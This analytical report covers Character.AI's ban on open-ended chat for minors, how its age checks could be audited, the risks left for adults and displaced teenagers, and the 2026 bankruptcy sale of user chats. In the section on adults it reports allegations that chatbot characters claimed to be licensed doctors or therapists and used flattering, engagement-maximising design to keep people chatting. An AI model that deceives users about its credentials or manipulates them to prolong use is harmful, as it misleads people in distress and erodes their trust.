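The most useful figure would be the share of minors whom the model classes as adults. The company cannot calculate it from declared ages, because the minors who matter most are those who lied about their age. It would need a sample of users with independently verified ages, such as teenagers who took part with their parents' consent. An outside auditor could then compare the model's estimates with the true ages.

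The auditor should report results for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds separately, because a model that missed many 17-year-olds but few younger children would be much less worrying than its overall error rate implied. The auditor should also separate new accounts from old ones and report how long the model takes to find a minor, which would test the more believable version of Kentucky's charge. To assess the appeals, the auditor would need to know how many flagged users took a selfie and how many of those who passed were under 18. The report should also include the share of adults wrongly flagged, because a company can make its record on minors look excellent by flagging nearly everyone.

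Character.AI may already have some of the evidence needed to tell whether the ban keeps minors out. If the company tracks use by age group, as Kentucky says, it could compare use before and after the ban. A large fall in chatting by declared minors would prove little, since their accounts lost access to chat. But if new accounts with adult birthdates jumped at the same time, and their habits matched those of the accounts that had just lost chat, that would suggest that many teenagers had signed up again as adults.

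## Whom the ban leaves unprotected

Even if Character.AI could identify every minor, adults would keep the same open-ended chat. Teenagers who had grown attached to a character would still have lost it within a month, and the company or a new owner could reverse the ban.

### Adults

Meetali Jain objected to the product's design. In an interview that Bloomberg Government carried, she said an age limit "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because adults are also susceptible to "the manipulation baked into these products." Character.AI earned money from subscriptions and, from mid-2025, from advertising inside the app, so it had a financial reason to keep people of any age chatting. If constant validation and a detailed memory harm users, as Garcia told the Senate, the ban protects minors but leaves adults exposed to both features. Jain expected the next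 wave of lawsuits to focus on adults, though she described no adult case in the published remarks.

Anand's defence of the ban partly supports Jain, because his uncertainty about the long-term effects of open-ended chat applies as much to a 30-year-old as to a 15-year-old. The usual reply is that adults may take risks with their own well-being that a company should not take with a child's. Many adults use the service to write fiction or for companionship, and barring them would end those uses to protect a group whose size nobody knows. Kathleen Farley, defending the ban for the tech industry, said companies watch how customers respond and make "their own judgments about what their product is supposed to do." On that view, Character.AI was entitled to treat adults differently. But Jain was not asking it to expel adults, and it could leave them free to chat while making the characters less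 flattering or less insistent on continuing a conversation.

The argument from free choice is weakest when a character misleads users about what they are choosing. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a petition against the company in the state's Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026, alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. An adult who believes that claim may follow bad advice or put off seeing a doctor, and a ban on minors does not prevent this.

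The disclaimers Anand relied on are less convincing when a character's profile contradicts them, as with the "Therapist" CNN found. The Pennsylvania petition is still only an allegation. Because it concerns a false credential, it is better evidence of a risk to adults than of how many adults were harmed.

The state attorneys general made broader allegations in November 2026. According to Constantin, they said that characters had drawn adults as well as children into explicit sexual exchanges, and that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. An adult may have wanted sexual role play with a chatbot. The health conversations are more worrying, because people in distress were confiding in characters that claimed expertise they did not have.

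Adults had some safeguards, including the hourly reminder, and the company's 2026 plans for crisis support covered them too. Such measures can help in an emergency if the system recognises what the user has said. They would do less for someone who was slowly giving up friends for a chatbot and never mentioned self-harm.

That slower harm is hard to measure in adults. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, so a link between heavy use and loneliness would not show which caused the other. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning some willing users to cut down and comparing them with the rest over several months.

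### Teenagers who lost their companions

Jodi Halpern, the Berkeley bioethicist who asked California for a public warning, welcomed the ban overall but worried about the weeks after it. She told KQED that parents did not realise how much their children loved the bots, and that a teenager might feel "like their best friend just died". She said at least some suicidal behaviour had been associated with abruptly losing such an attachment. California's public health department did not tell KQED whether it would issue the warning.

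KQED connected her concern to Setzer's case. He became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later understood this as a mix of withdrawal and grief. One case can't show how common this reaction is, and a teenager who loses a phone also loses contact with friends, not only with a chatbot. But the case suggests why a parent who learns of a child's attachment to a chatbot might do better to talk about it before cutting off access.

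Teenagers had 27 days between the announcement and the deadline. The company limited their daily use and listed places to find support. It also publicised the change in the app, on its blog and help pages, and in user forums on Reddit and Discord, so that teenagers "would have time to adjust", according to its spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence.

Robbie Torney, a senior director at Common Sense Media, thought this was too little. He preferred the time limits to a sudden cut-off but said a more gradual reduction would be safer. He wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians or telehealth appointments, and to teach parents how to recognise dependence on a chatbot and talk about it. In his view the company was "pulling the plug without taking responsibility for the harm they've caused". The request about parents seems especially reasonable because, according to Torney, many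 did not know their children used chatbots, so a notice on Discord was unlikely to reach them.

These warnings conflict with the complaint that the ban came too late. Critics who thought open-ended chat was dangerous wanted children out of it quickly, while Halpern and Torney feared that a quick exit would harm some of them. Both problems stem from the decision to admit minors. By October 2025, the company had to choose between exposing children for more weeks and cutting them off more abruptly. It announced one deadline for all minors, but it could have reduced the conflict by closing chat to new teenage users at once and phasing it out more slowly for those already attached.

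Halpern and Torney spoke before that deadline, so their remarks are predictions. To test these predictions, researchers would have to follow teenagers as they lost access to their chatbots, and distinguish casual users from those who relied on the chatbots.

Some teenagers may also have had no wind-down period. A 15-year-old who had claimed to be 20 did not have the daily limit for minors, and could have lost access to chat as soon as the company's age model identified them as a minor. Better age checks would identify more of these teenagers. The company could help them by giving each newly identified minor the same notice and support it gave the others.

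### A promise that a new owner could drop

In their notice, the states told the bankruptcy court that the ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer. Anand had expected to restore chat for minors eventually, and a new owner would have made no promise to keep the ban.

According to Bot Mutiny, the states had earlier worked with the company on binding terms to cover the possible violations they had found, but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. Their notice warned buyers about what the states would expect and reserved the right to object later, but it was not a lawsuit or a formal objection to a sale.

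Rijo counted nine conditions. For minors, the states wanted limits on open-ended chat and age assurance that did not rely only on self-declared birthdates. Other conditions would protect adults too:

- The buyer would remove characters that presented themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, provide safeguards for users in crisis, and stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters were human.
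- It would run a privacy programme, let users opt out of advertising across all their devices, and train models on chats only as far as users and parents had validly consented.
- All users would get a chance to delete their data before any sale.

Rijo (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the company's standard contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions. A judge could still attach them to the order approving a sale.

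Conditions set by a court would bind only the buyer of one service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a federal law covering every chatbot company. Allie Maloney, the advocacy group's policy analyst, proposes a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. They would have to test their products for child safety and publish the results. If a company neglected the duty and a child was harmed, the family would have a clearer basis for suing.

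Maloney points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. She says companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments when these no longer suit their business, and that large AI companies had followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. She also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, as Anand reported seeing after Character.AI's earlier restrictions. This movement is a strong reason to prefer a law to one company's rule.

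But a duty of care would not necessarily make the ban permanent. A new owner could reopen chat to 16-year-olds and argue that better filters and time limits were reasonable precautions. A court might not rule on that argument until after a child had been harmed, although published safety tests could expose problems sooner. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors would be clearer, but it would also rule out any design that later proved safe. Maloney's proposal is about harm to minors, so it would do little to address Jain's complaint about adults.

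### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, attributed its problems to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running and said in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would otherwise wind the service down.

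Its finances had been poor for years. Bot Mutiny, relaying 404 Media's account of a declaration Adams filed in court, reported that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Revenue from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month, little more than half the average monthly computing bill for 2025. The company cut costs by using cheaper chips, reducing staff and adapting other developers' freely available models, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

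None of these explanations includes the ban as a cause. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", which includes the years when teenagers could chat freely. The ban may have reduced advertising and subscription income, but it also removed conversations that cost money to run, and the reported figures do not separate the two effects.

Safety did affect the sale. The company's banker said that litigation and regulatory problems had deterred bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, but not for the chatbot service. The company made this its stalking-horse bid, an opening offer that rivals must beat. The states objected that the arrangement favoured Disney, which would keep Anand and other former Character.AI staff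 even if it lost (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

### The dispute over users' chats

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made a separate $10 million offer for the service itself. The company was registered on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and its contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a court-ordered privacy ombudsman then withdrew their objections to its role as lead bidder, Giella reported, and the judge approved it.

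Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also reported that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Rob Bonta joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposing the plan, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The coalition said the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

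The states quoted the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Character.AI argued that the chats would move with a working service, so that users could keep their accounts and histories, and that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer." Bot Mutiny also noted that the policy did not promise never to transfer data. Selling a business that holds records does differ from selling the records themselves, since a user who wants to continue a story needs the old chats. But the difference matters little to someone who confided in a "therapist" character and does not want a new owner to have the conversation. Letting people delete their data before the sale, as the states asked, would serve both kinds of user.

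### What the buyer has to keep

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company valued its offer at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence does not include user data.

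Neither deal was final as of 6 December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

When it announced the result, the company said that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. This concession answers much of the states' objection about children's chats, but it depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to children. Chats from minors it had misclassified as adults, a concern the states had raised earlier, could still be transferred. So could the childhood conversations of someone who has since turned 18, if the company goes by users' current age. The company did not explain how it would treat either group.

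Teenagers kept their old chats and features such as Stories after the ban, but the exclusion could mean they lose those too if their accounts do not move to the new owner. The company did not say whether they could save their chats first or open new accounts afterwards.

It also did not say that the buyer must keep the ban, only that Smirks and Pangs was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the service. That commitment is general enough that the buyer could readmit minors to open-ended chat with new filters and still claim to honour it. The judge could remove the doubt by writing the restriction into the sale order and requiring the buyer to get the court's or the states' consent before changing it.
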